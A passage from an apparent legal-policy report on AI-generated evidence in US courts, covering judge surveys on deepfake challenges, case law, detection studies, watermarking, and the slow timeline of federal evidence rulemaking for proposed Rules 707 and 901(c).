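Utah's rule drafters waited for the federal committee, and those in Texas at least monitored its work. Legislatures were less willing to wait, though Utah's did borrow the federal committee's text before the committee had finished work on it. Louisiana diverged most clearly, because the duties it places on lawyers don't depend on any federal evidence rule.

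In the abstract reprinted by Legal Theory Blog, Bellin writes that states "have been unable to reach consensus on a solution." The table supports this if he means that they have adopted no common rule. But the phrase suggests that states tried to agree and failed, and there is little sign of that. Nobody on the Utah committee is on record as objecting to the substance of Rule 707, and the California bill passed with no votes against it. Bellin is also writing about a narrower problem, a lay witness who tells the jury what AI concluded. Louisiana's act was not aimed at that problem, and California's bill was mainly about fabrication, so neither is a competing solution. New York's bills would have covered it, but they stalled.

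Utah is the only one of the five states with an enacted rule on this point, and its rule took effect seven months before Bellin's abstract appeared on the blog. The published federal rule might not have covered Bellin's example of an officer who reports ChatGPT's conclusion. Utah's rule covers a machine's "conclusion" when it is "accompanied by lay testimony," and its condition about experts is looser. A judge who read that condition literally could apply the rule to the officer and exclude the chatbot's answer as unreliable. If the judge read the condition the same way as the federal one, the gap Bellin describes would still exist in Utah.

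## How often courts have met AI evidence problems

Utah's rule drafters waited partly because the judges they polled had seen no deepfake that the existing rules could not handle. The federal committee relied on similar evidence in May 2026, when Furman cited a Federal Judicial Center survey to explain the decision to wait on deepfakes. The survey covers only deepfakes, so the evidence on machine output has to come from written rulings and lawyers' accounts of their own cases.

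### The survey of federal judges

Center researchers Ashley Walters, Meghan Dunn and Timothy Lau reported the results in a memo of March 25, 2026, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules printed in its May agenda book. On January 15 the Center had sent a questionnaire to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. It did not survey appeals judges or state judges. By January 30, when the survey closed, 931 judges, or 45 percent, had responded. The response rate was highest among bankruptcy judges, at 55 percent, and was 42 percent among district judges.

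Of the 929 judges who answered the main question, fifteen (1.6 percent) said that a litigant in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. Six were district judges, seven magistrate judges and two bankruptcy judges.

Ten of the fifteen judges had seen one challenge during 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges in two years, or about one per responding judge every seventy years. If the judges who did not respond saw challenges at the same rate, the total for all judges surveyed would be between 53 and 62. The actual total could easily be lower, since judges who had seen a deepfake dispute had more reason to fill in the form.

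Of the thirteen district and magistrate judges who had seen challenges, nine had seen them only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases, and two in both. The large share of civil cases is a little surprising, because much of the worry about deepfakes concerns innocent defendants.

The researchers also asked for case names, and four judges gave enough detail for them to find the case. None of the four led to a ruling on whether AI had fabricated anything:

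- In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik* (2023), the challenger's expert report arrived too late, so the judge's order reveals little about how a court would decide such a dispute.
- In *United States v. Sheffler* (2022), the parties argued over a zoomed-in clip of video that was already in evidence. The researchers did not think this was the kind of manipulation that concerned the committee.
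- In another case, the researchers found no trace of the dispute in the court's records.
- The last was a Texas case in which an informant had fooled prosecutors.

Two more judges, who gave less detail, said that a concern about authenticity had never become a dispute they had to decide. Some of the fifteen were therefore counting something other than a contested deepfake, so even 1.6 percent probably overstates how often judges have had to rule on one.

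### What a count of challenges leaves out

The same figure could be far lower than the number of fakes, because a judge sees a challenge only if somebody suspects the recording. A person whose voice or face appears in a fake usually knows it is false and has good reason to object. But there may be no objection to fabricated security footage of a stranger, or to a fake message in the voice of someone who has died.

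The survey's count of challenges is consistent with very different numbers of fakes. Suppose that half of 26 challenges concerned evidence that was actually fake. The judges' courts would have received 130 fakes if parties challenged one in ten, but only about fourteen if they challenged nine in ten.

Some fakes also never come to a judge's attention. A lawyer may confront the other side and get the item withdrawn, or the case may settle. The Utah photograph that turned out to come from the internet never became evidence, so a survey like this one would have missed it.

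The questionnaire defined a deepfake as an image, video or audio, which left out fabricated text messages, emails and documents. The committee's draft covers text, and a fake text message is easier to make than a fake video. The questionnaire also left out state courts, which handle divorces, custody disputes and most restraining orders. In those cases, the parties often have recordings of each other and no lawyer to examine them. Utah's poll had only twenty respondents, too few to fill that gap.

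The survey's figures also stop at the end of 2025. A new federal rule could not take effect before December 2029, after four more years of improvement in the tools for making fakes. A low rate in 2025 is good evidence that courts could manage without a rule then, but weaker evidence that they could in 2029.

### Which judges want a rule

The researchers asked every judge whether the authentication rules "should" change to address deepfake challenges. Of the judges who had never seen a challenge, 487 of 889 (55 percent) said yes, as did five of the fifteen who had seen one. Most of the judges who responded therefore favored a change, but almost all of those in favor had never seen a challenge, and they made up only about a quarter of the judges the Center contacted.

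Fifteen judges are too few to show that handling a deepfake dispute makes judges less likely to favor a rule. If one picked fifteen judges at random from the inexperienced group, there would be about an 8 percent chance that five or fewer favored a rule, so the difference could be chance. The question also did not describe a particular rule, so a judge who wanted only a notice requirement would have given the same answer as one who wanted a higher standard of proof.

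The answers about the challenger's burden are more useful to the committee. Among judges with no experience, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before looking into an accusation of fakery, as the working draft does. Of the seventeen judges who described what they had done, including two who skipped the main question, only eight had required one. Two of those eight had demanded expert evidence, which almost none of the inexperienced judges said they would do.

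The numbers are again small, but judges' practice seems to vary more than their intentions. Some challengers did not have to make any showing, while others apparently needed an expert. This variation is a better argument for a rule than the 55 percent, because a rule can provide consistency between courtrooms even if disputes are rare.

### Proved fabrications

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the California housing case with the badly synchronized witness videos, the judge found that the exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed the plaintiffs' lawsuit as punishment. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra thought the case supported arguments both for and against a new rule. The threat of dismissal may deter people from submitting deepfakes, which makes a rule less necessary, but a rule would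 have given the judge a procedure for the exhibits whose authenticity she could not determine. It would not have given her technical expertise, and she would still have had to decide whether the plaintiffs' proof was good enough.

In the Texas case, which did more damage, an informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case but gave no explanation in the court's records. The truth did not come out in open court until January 21, 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. The researchers learned of the case from a survey response.

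The informant's guilty plea settles that the evidence was false, but Brinsa points out that nobody has established that he made it with generative AI. Brinsa adds that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught the fabrication. The working draft might not have applied even at trial, since it covers only generative AI. It would not have prevented the indictment, because the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries.

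The case does show that convincing false recordings can get through a federal investigation without a ruling on their authenticity. Judges and researchers searching written decisions would not have found the case. The known fabrications are probably unrepresentative, since the California videos were crude and the Texas informant ended up in court himself.

### Accusations that nobody proved

Accusations are much easier to find than proved fakes. Most of the following come from the digest of cases in Capra's April 2026 memo.

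| Case | Disputed item | Basis for the accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Huang v. Tesla* (California, 2023) | Video of Elon Musk discussing Autopilot | Musk's fame makes him a target | Court reproached Tesla |
| *Cyrulnik* (federal, New York, 2023) | Audiovisual material | Late expert report | Not decided |
| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (federal, 2026) | Police body-camera video | The plaintiff's allegation | Not decided |
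| *DeMissie v. Ford* (federal, Nevada, 2026) | Casino and police footage | A jolt in the video | Rejected |
| *United States v. Martinez* (federal, California, 2026) | Wiretap recordings | The defendant's allegation | Left to the jury |
| *Burnley v. Valentin* (federal, Virginia, 2026) | Recorded phone call | The defendant's denial | Recording found authentic |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa, 2026) | Video of sexual abuse | Publicity about deepfakes | Video admitted |
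| *Matter of M.S.* (New York, 2026) | Videos of child sexual abuse | Technical skill of someone who held the files | Videos not authenticated |

In *Huang*, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of its chief executive, Elon Musk, was authentic. Tesla refused because Musk might be a target for deepfakes. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website describes this as an attempt to cry "deepfake" without a basis. Tesla could have asked Musk whether he had made the statements, which makes its refusal a purer example of the liar's dividend than a criminal defendant's denial.

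*Bryan* was one of the first federal lawsuits to allege that deepfake evidence had been used to convict someone. The court never examined the footage, because the plaintiff had filed some claims too late and should have brought others as a challenge to his imprisonment.

The accuser prevailed only in *Matter of M.S.*, which began in family court, but the majority did not find that the videos were fake. Judge Troutman, one of the dissenters, worried that a party could now force the other side to disprove a deepfake just by raising the possibility of one.

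Iowa's highest court has since taken the opposite approach. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes its ruling in *Amyda*, which upheld the lower appeals court's decision. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothes and body, and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video or established the file's history, and the defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. The court held that the details the woman recognized were enough.

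The defendant also relied on the best-evidence rule, under which a copy is generally admissible unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video, so that argument failed too.

New York's majority had given this kind of matching little weight. Under its reasoning, the Iowa video would have been hard to admit, since it had no eyewitness, no device and no file history. The cases differ in that a person with technical skill had held the New York files. Even so, a prosecutor could not be confident that a New York court would admit the Iowa evidence. BTLJ had already called the few rulings on deepfakes "staggeringly inconsistent."

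Most courts have taken an approach closer to Iowa's. In a 2024 case, *Mooney v. State*, Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes and held that the party offering evidence does not have to rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity. A federal appeals court took the same view in *Schram*, where a defendant suggested without evidence that images of a child might be virtual. These decisions support the committee's view that courts can reject unsupported accusations under existing law, while New York's decisions support the reply that existing law does not always lead to that result.

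The catalogue is much less useful for assessing the more ambitious half of the working draft, which would raise the proponent's burden once a challenger produces real evidence of fabrication. None of the eight accusations clearly came with such evidence and led to a decision on it. In *Mendones*, where the evidence of fabrication was overwhelming, the judge dealt with the exhibits without a new standard. Some judges may well have had to admit a recording they thought was probably fake, but the catalogue contains no such case.

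The timing of recent rulings gives some support to people who want a rule sooner. Capra had found no reported deepfake cases when he argued for waiting, but his April 11 memo covers six rulings from 2026. Lawyers may be alleging deepfakes more often, or judges may be writing about those allegations more often. Either way, the survey closed too early to count those rulings.

### AI exhibits that nobody disguised

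AI evidence can cause problems even when everyone knows it is AI-generated. At an Arizona manslaughter sentencing, the sister of the victim, Christopher Pelkey, presented an AI avatar of him that spoke to the judge. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that a court later found the video carried "undue emotional weight." An appeals court overturned the sentence because of it, according to an October 2026 entry in internetcases' *Posts tagged with "AI"*.

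Neither federal draft is aimed at this problem. Nobody offered the avatar as a real recording, and it did not present a conclusion that would require an expert. The federal evidence rules also do not govern sentencing. The appeals court corrected the error under existing law, but only after a judge had imposed the sentence.

Enhanced video is closer to the committee's concerns. In *Washington v. Puloka*, the defense openly offered a phone video that it had sharpened with AI, and the judge excluded it. The case belongs with machine output, because counting it as a deepfake case would make fabrication look more common than it is, and leaving it out would hide an AI evidence problem that a court had to solve.

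### Machine output in written rulings

Nobody has surveyed judges about machine output. The nearest substitute is *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which draws on nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, found by searching the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Twelve were in civil cases and seven in criminal cases. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in twelve of the nineteen, and excluded it or thought it inadmissible in the other seven.

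Only one of the cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic*, someone had allegedly used it to decrypt and organize the messages that prosecutors wanted to introduce. The rest concerned evidence such as emails, bank records and location data.

The one case found in more than six years gives only limited support to the Justice Department's view that the problem is largely hypothetical, because the search could find only written opinions that cite Rule 901(b)(9). A judge who wrote about the facial-recognition match in the robbery example might discuss only Rules 403 and 701. The study was designed to find out what would happen if the committee repealed Rule 901(b)(9), and it answers that question well, but it did not try to count all cases involving AI evidence.

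The individual cases in the study are more helpful than the total count. In *Loma Deli Grocery v. United States* (2021), a federal court in New York suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, though not the underlying data. Several commenters wanted Rule 707 to draw a similar distinction, and the court reached it without a new rule. Other courts in the study considered digital evidence that came in through lay witnesses, including a screenshot of computer file data and a laundromat's surveillance video. Judges clearly vary in how much they ask about accuracy, but nearly all of these examples involve ordinary software, which the May 2026 redraft of Rule 707 would not cover.

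### Machine output in criminal cases

Owens and Capra say the problem has already reached criminal cases, while Allman searched for examples of AI output offered without an expert and found almost none. The cases raised in the debate do not quite settle the disagreement. Prosecutors in *Archambault* called an expert, *Arteaga* was about disclosure before trial, *Gatlin* and the Detroit lawsuit were about wrongful arrests, and the judge in *Daniels* refused the lay testimony. None of these involved a jury hearing an AI match from an officer who could not explain it. The closest is *Gafford*, the AirTag case, in which the lay witness was the victim.

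Such a case would be hard to find even if the practice were common. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a match can persuade a defendant to plead before any judge considers whether a jury should hear it. Police can also use the match as a lead and then ask an eyewitness to pick the suspect out of a set of photographs, so the prosecutor may never mention the software at trial. The unwritten rulings that Owens described would hide still more cases.

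These explanations make the absence of reported cases poor evidence that the gap is harmless, but a match that affects only an arrest or a plea also falls outside Rule 707. The committee needs to know how often a party presents a program's conclusion at trial through someone who cannot explain it. Federal defenders and prosecutors are most likely to know, and asking them would probably not take long, since the Center's deepfake survey collected 931 answers in about two weeks.

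## Whether judges, jurors and experts can detect fabricated media

The survey of federal judges counted only recordings that somebody had suspected. Current law depends on people having such suspicions and being right about them. Lawyers cross-examine the witness who vouches for a recording, forensic experts sometimes examine it, and jurors decide whether to believe it.

### How often people get it right

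Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this assumption on 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Their overall accuracy was slightly but significantly below chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text.

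They were also too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. In the harassment case, the first error could hurt a landlord whose voice someone has cloned, and the second could hurt a tenant who filmed a real threat or received it as a text message.

Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how badly they had done. A judge therefore can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to look more carefully.

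An earlier study, *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), tested people on images, video, audio and clips that combined sound and picture. Participants spotted the synthetic ones about half the time.

How well people detect fake video depends heavily on how it was made. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real and half made with Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. Viewers were right 60 percent of the time overall, and they recognized real footage as real 64 percent of the time. They caught 79 percent of the fakes that animated a still image, 49 percent of those that extended a scene beyond its original frame, and 43 percent of those made from a written description.

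Those figures give a rough idea of how much a judge or juror learns by watching a disputed video. The viewers called real footage real 64 percent of the time, and they called clips made from a written description real 57 percent of the time. They were therefore only about 1.12 times as likely to call real footage real as to call that kind of fake real. Suppose a judge thinks a video is 80 percent likely to be genuine, then watches it and finds it convincing. If the judge is no better than those viewers at telling real footage from fake, the estimate should rise only to about 82 percent. If the only plausible fake were an animated still, it should rise to 92 percent.

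These percentages depend on which fakes researchers choose to show. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers generated videos with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and kept those that looked realistic. They then tested 58 candidates, real and synthetic, on 100 people and used the results to pick the final 42. That is a sensible way to study hard cases, but forgers are less careful. A court that receives something like the badly synchronized videos in *Mendones* will do better than chance at spotting the fake.

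Kumar and Burtscher surveyed 400 American voters, who also frequently mistook authentic political clips for deepfakes. The results are preliminary, and people have political reasons to reject these clips, whereas a juror in a landlord-tenant case would not have such reasons.

### How a trial differs from an experiment

Jurors rarely judge a clip by itself. They may watch a recording many times, hear where it came from, and see the person who made it cross-examined. In a typical experiment, such as *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), participants watch 20 five-second clips, knowing that some are AI-generated, and judge each one after watching it. The clips in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) were longer and had sound, but they featured public figures, whose voices and views participants might already know, whereas jurors usually know nothing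 about the person in a recording.

Testimony could help or hurt jurors' accuracy. It gives them information beyond what the recording shows, so Cheng expects them to manage. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who wrote one of the first articles on deepfakes in court in 2020, still thinks courts have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab (2026). Low scores on a classification test don't refute her view, because those tools include much more than visual inspection. But an honest witness who has been fooled will survive cross-examination, and someone then has to judge the recording itself.

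An experiment could separate these effects by giving mock jurors the same disputed recording with and without a witness, an expert or a warning from the judge. Classification tests can't separate them. They also can't measure how much weight jurors give to a program's conclusion, such as the facial-recognition score of 94, so they are much more relevant to Rule 901(c) than to Rule 707.

Real juries have begun to decide whether media is fake in prosecutions for making deepfakes, where the state has to prove the fabrication. In New Hampshire's first such case, a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that AI made something. But the verdict is weak evidence of what jurors can detect, because juries acquit for many reasons and proof beyond a reasonable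 doubt is a much higher bar than anything in Rule 901.

### Automatic detectors

Software that looks for traces of AI generation is a possible substitute for human eyes. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on videos from 15 current generators without first retraining the detectors on those generators. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector would score 100 percent, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

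The detectors averaged 68.4 percent on a set of videos whose genuine examples came from YouTube. If the scores for real and fake videos followed bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level could be right about 63 percent of the time on both kinds. That is close to the human average in the Sarfraz experiment.

Heavy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, cut the average on that set to 45.4 percent, meaning the typical detector scored genuine videos as slightly more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. On a set whose genuine examples were laboratory recordings, the average fell only from 68.9 to 61.1 percent, and on a third set it fell from 63.0 to 50.5 percent. Court exhibits probably resemble YouTube videos more than laboratory recordings.

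Compression most affected the detectors that did best on clean files, because they relied on tiny irregularities that compression erases. Weaker detectors relied on coarser signs that survived. A court therefore can't choose a detector by its ranking alone, since the ranking may reverse for a video sent through a messaging app. The test used severe compression, and light compression would have less effect.

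Engineers know about this problem and have not found an easy fix. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports a negative result for a detector that combined several techniques, each recommended by earlier research for coping with compression. That result does not rule out a better design.

Detectors would be especially risky as a routine screen. Suppose one exhibit in a hundred is fake, and courts run 10,000 exhibits through a detector that is right 63 percent of the time. It would flag 63 fakes and about 3,660 genuine exhibits, so only about one flagged exhibit in sixty would be fake. A flag is more useful when there is already a reason to doubt the exhibit. If a judge thought an item equally likely to be real or fake, a flag would raise the chance that it was fake to 63 percent. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recommend using technical screening in this second way, as one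 part of an inquiry that no single tool decides.

A detector's result is also machine output, so a challenger who wants jurors to hear that software rated a video 90 percent likely to be fake is in much the same position as the prosecutor with the facial-recognition match. Under Rule 707, the challenger would have to show that the detector works on files like this one, possibly without knowing which generator made the alleged fake or how many times the file has been compressed. A judge deciding whether to admit the video could consider the score more freely but ought to ask the same questions.

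### What the experts told the committee

On the Boston panel, both industry witnesses doubted that detection could work. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting them. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell authentic media from media made by recent models, and that making such media now takes little time or money.

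Norder's claim is close to what the experiments found. It fits the Wang study and the results for clips made from written descriptions, but it is too strong for animated stills, which viewers usually caught. Anderson's claim is a prediction, and the evidence for it is less direct. Detectors still beat chance on clean files, and those in the *SynthForensics* test had not yet been trained on the generators used in the test. Retraining would probably help for a while, but forgers can adapt too, and *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) describes the result as a continuing "cat-and-mouse game."

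Brinsa does not report what the academic and government experts on the panel said, but one of them, Hany Farid, has often discussed the subject elsewhere. Kupferschmidt (2026) explains in a profile for *Science* that Farid checks whether shadows, reflections and the geometry of a scene are physically consistent. Farid concedes that AI has made this harder but still emphasizes human expertise combined with forensic techniques. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that he had begun to doubt his own abilities.

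Farid and Anderson agree that detection is getting harder but disagree about whether experts will keep any useful ability to detect fakes. The disagreement matters to a court because an expert who is right 75 percent of the time is still worth hearing. Farid's methods also depend on what was recorded. He can measure shadows in a video of a sunlit street, but a thirty-second voice recording has none, so the landlord would need an audio specialist or an examination of the tenant's phone.

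Anderson was not very optimistic about labeling either. She told the committee that companies use different watermarking systems, so no single test works on every file. She expected these systems to improve but never become completely reliable. Her doubts make her testimony more credible, since her job includes content provenance and she had some reason to oversell it.

### What labels can prove

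Companies are developing several ways to record where a file came from. A *watermark* is a signal, sometimes invisible, that an AI system puts into its own output. *Content credentials* are signed records attached to a file. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* describes the coalition behind them, which includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The credentials let "good-faith actors" verify a video cryptographically. Farid suggested in a webinar, according to Government Technology, that companies could also keep a *fingerprint* of everything their systems generate, so that a court could send OpenAI or Midjourney an image and ask whether their systems made it.

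All three are more informative when a court finds something than when it finds nothing.

| Label | What it can establish when found | Why its absence proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular company's system made or processed the item | Other generators may not add one, and people can remove some marks |
| Content credentials | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Many cameras don't add them, and copies can lose them |
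| Stored fingerprint | A particular company's system generated the item | The forger may have used another company's system, or software on a home computer |

Some watermarks are very easy to remove. The researchers in the eye-tracking study cropped the visible ones out of their Veo 3.1 clips so that participants would not see them. Invisible marks are harder to remove, and Norder's work at Meta has included assessing how well marks survive ordinary handling and how much worse detection gets when someone tries to defeat it.

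Finding a watermark does not settle a dispute either. This is clearest with text, which the committee's draft covers. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had begun watermarking Claude's writing and that Google already did something similar with Gemini's. The model uses certain words slightly more often than equally suitable alternatives, which leaves a statistical pattern. If a tenant asked Claude to correct the grammar in a real complaint to her landlord, the letter might be watermarked even though nothing in it was false. The watermark would help prove that AI contributed to the wording, but it would not show whether she sent the letter in March, which is what the parties dispute.

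A file's credentials can show that a phone recorded it at a certain time and that nobody has edited it. They can't show that a recorded voice is real, because a phone will also record a cloned voice playing from a speaker.

### Whether a challenger can make the first showing

The draft of Rule 901(c) requires a challenger to produce evidence of fabrication before the proponent's burden rises. If that meant spotting flaws in the recording, few people could do it, and fewer each year. Capra's September memo proposes a broader list of facts that could support the showing:

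- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- the absence of the original file when a party offers a copy
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- audio or synchronization glitches
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight describe anything a person could see or hear in the item. The list therefore fits the evidence on detection well. The landlord does not need to detect a fabrication by ear if he has phone records showing no call that evening.

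Several entries, however, are weak evidence on their own. Genuine files commonly lack metadata or show signs of compression, and compression also causes the detectors to fail. Independent evidence that contradicts the item is much stronger, and it will stay useful however good the fakes become.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the first step easier. The challenger would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI generated or materially altered the evidence, and the proponent would then have to meet the preponderance standard. The landlord might meet the challenger's requirement by pointing out that the tenant has only a copy and can't explain what happened to the original, even though this might not be enough to support a finding of fabrication. The lower requirement would help challengers who can't access the other side's phone.

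But their own results are a reason for caution. Participants were too quick to dismiss genuine video and text, and lawyers and judges did no better than anyone else. A lower threshold would send more genuine recordings to judges who may share that bias, and would shift the burden to the honest party. The proposal is safer if judges follow the rest of it and look at custody, provenance and expert evidence before trusting their own impressions.

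### Whether a judge is better placed than a jury

Delfino told Law360 in 2024 that judges should decide authenticity partly because studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. Later research supports that premise but gives no reason to think that judges can detect them. The Wang study does not refute Capra's point that judges are "repeat players," because that is not quite the same as saying that legal training helps. But practice improves judgment mostly when people find out whether they were right, and a judge who admits a recording may never learn that it was fake.

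Judges have better means of investigating than jurors. They can order a party to hand over the original file, hold a hearing before trial, appoint an expert, and take a week to decide. They can also consider material that jurors may not hear. If a judge excludes a fake, jurors never have to try to forget it. These are good reasons to give judges the second step of the draft rule, but they apply only when judges use those powers. A judge who just plays the recording in chambers and decides that it sounds real adds almost nothing to what twelve jurors could do.

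In the earlier voice-recording example, the judge treated the missing call record as six times as likely if the recording was fake, which lowered the estimated probability that it was genuine from 80 percent to 40. By comparison, a viewer's impression of the hardest fakes in the Sarfraz experiment would change the odds by a factor of about 1.1.

### Whether a file's history will count for more than its appearance

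When photographs and video were new as evidence, judges often checked their history by asking for negatives or examining timestamps, Farid recalled in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). Digital methods of checking history are less dependable. Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator, told a symposium that the technology for tracking the chain of custody of deepfakes wasn't ready yet.

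A recording's history can also help rebut a baseless claim that it was altered. Farid gave the example of lawyers falsely claiming that police body-camera footage was altered, which he thought people could believe where they distrust the police. A department that signs each video as the camera records it would have good evidence against such a claim, whether or not its officers behaved well in the video. But the department alone decides how long to keep the files, so defendants need access to those records as much as prosecutors do.

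Private individuals will have more trouble authenticating recordings. If the tenant no longer has the original file, her genuine recording has almost no documented history, and a messaging app may have compressed away the detail an expert would need to vouch for it.

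## What slow rulemaking means for governing AI

Phones, messaging apps and AI generators will probably change several times before a new federal rule could apply to the tenant's recording. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) described Rule 707 as "over three years away from taking effect." Rule 901(c) cannot take effect any sooner.

### How long each stage takes

The recent change to Rule 801(d)(1)(A), on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements, met little resistance, so its dates give a fair idea of how long rulemaking takes when nothing goes wrong. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of May 2, 2025* (2025), the public sent only eight comments, most of them favorable, and the committee approved the change by 8 votes to 1. Twenty-two states already had broader rules than the federal one.

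| Stage | Dates for Rule 801(d)(1)(A) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | August 2024 to February 2025 | 6 months |
| Evidence Committee's final vote | May 2, 2025 | 2½ months |
| Standing Committee and Judicial Conference | To October 2025 | 5 months |
| Supreme Court | To April 8, 2026 | 6 months |
| Congress | To December 1, 2026 | 8 months |

That is about 27½ months for a change that hardly anyone opposed. The last 19 of those months came after the Evidence Committee finished its work on May 2, 2025.

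Congress wrote some of this delay into the law, since its May 1 and December 1 dates add at least seven months to every rule. The rest comes from the judiciary's own schedule.

Proposed rules are normally published once a year, in August, so a rule that misses one August has to wait for the next. This is why a single meeting could delay Rule 707 so much. Purdue Global Law School (2026) gave December 1, 2027, as the earliest effective date if the committee approved the published text in May 2026. Redrafting the rule and publishing it again that summer would have moved the date to December 2028. The committee decided to hold a conference first, which moved the date to December 2029.

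Even that date assumes no delays. The Evidence Committee and the Standing Committee would have to approve the redraft for publication by June 2027. The public would comment until February 2028, and both committees would have to give final approval that spring. The Judicial Conference would vote in September 2028, the Court would adopt the rule by May 1, 2029, and Congress would have until December to act. If the new round of comments led to another substantial redraft, the date would move again.

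### Comparison with other amendments

Work on the AI rules has not been unusually slow for the committee. The most similar rules are the 2017 rules on certificates, Rule 902(13) for machine records and Rule 902(14) for copies of electronic data.

| Amendment | Committee began work | Published | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 902(13) and (14), certified electronic evidence | 2014 | August 2015 | December 2017 |
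| Rule 702, expert witnesses | 2017 | August 2021 | December 2023 |
| Rule 801(d)(1)(A), earlier statements | 2018 or before | August 2024 | Due December 2026 |
| Rule 609, past convictions | 2018 | August 2025 | December 2027 at the earliest |
| Rule 707, machine output | October 2023 | August 2025; redraft August 2027 at the earliest | December 2029 at the earliest |

Each finished amendment in the table took, or is due to take, about 28 months from publication to effect. The time before publication, when the committee was deciding what it wanted, varied much more. The certificate rules took about a year, perhaps because they saved both sides the trouble of producing a witness and left the opposing party free to object to the record's reliability. Rule 702 took almost four years.

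Rule 707 went out for comment less than two years after the committee took up AI, which was quick. It was then delayed two years because the text was not ready. If the redraft takes effect in December 2029, the project will have taken six years and two months, almost exactly as long as the change to Rule 702. The committee has been treating AI like any other contested subject, which is a problem because the technology changes faster than those subjects did.

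Rule 609 shows how much a proposal can shrink in the later stages of rulemaking. According to the May 2025 minutes, the Justice Department had opposed any change since the subject first came up in 2018. The original proposal was to abolish the rule, but the committee reduced it to adding the word "substantially" to the test for using a defendant's past convictions and setting an end date for measuring how old a conviction is. In the fall of 2024, the members were evenly split on whether to keep the subject on the agenda. The department then helped shorten the explanatory note, and in May 2026 it voted for the amendment.

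The proposed change to Rule 609 had the support of 14 of its 15 commenters and, for a while, the Justice Department. But Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reported in the fall of 2026 that the senior executive arm of the Judicial Conference had intervened and that the department had "abruptly" withdrawn its support. Rule 707 has never had broad support from commenters or the department's backing, so December 2029 is an optimistic date for it.

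### What a draft in reserve saves

Because rulemaking is slow, the committee has drafted Rule 901(c) in advance and is holding it. According to Furman, this would make the rule "ready to go without delay" when courts needed it. But only the text would be ready. The committee has never published the draft, so comment and review would still take 28 months.

Suppose that in January 2028 a run of convincing fakes in federal trials persuades the members to act. With a finished draft, they could vote in May 2028 to publish it and have a rule in force in December 2030. If they had to start writing, they would probably miss publication that August, and the rule would take effect in December 2031. The reserve draft would therefore shorten a wait of nearly four years by one year.

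If the fakes appear in June 2028 instead, the draft may save no time. The next publication date is August 2029 either way, and the committee would have two meetings before then to write a rule. That is enough time for a first draft, because the members decided in November 2024 to write Rule 707 and voted to publish it the following May.

Rule 707 is also an example of how a hasty draft can delay a rule, because it needed a second round of comment. Rule 901(c) is less likely to need one. The committee had discussed deepfakes at six meetings before May 2026, and Furman told members that they had largely agreed on the rule's substance. The main benefit of the reserve draft may therefore be that it lowers the risk of a bad first version.

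The committee could save more time by publishing the draft now and holding it after the comments come in. In the January 2028 example, it could give final approval in May 2028 and have a rule in force in December 2029, about 23 months after the problem appeared. According to Purdue Global Law School, the committee acknowledged in late 2025 that the long timeline might justify approving Rule 901(c) in the spring of 2026.

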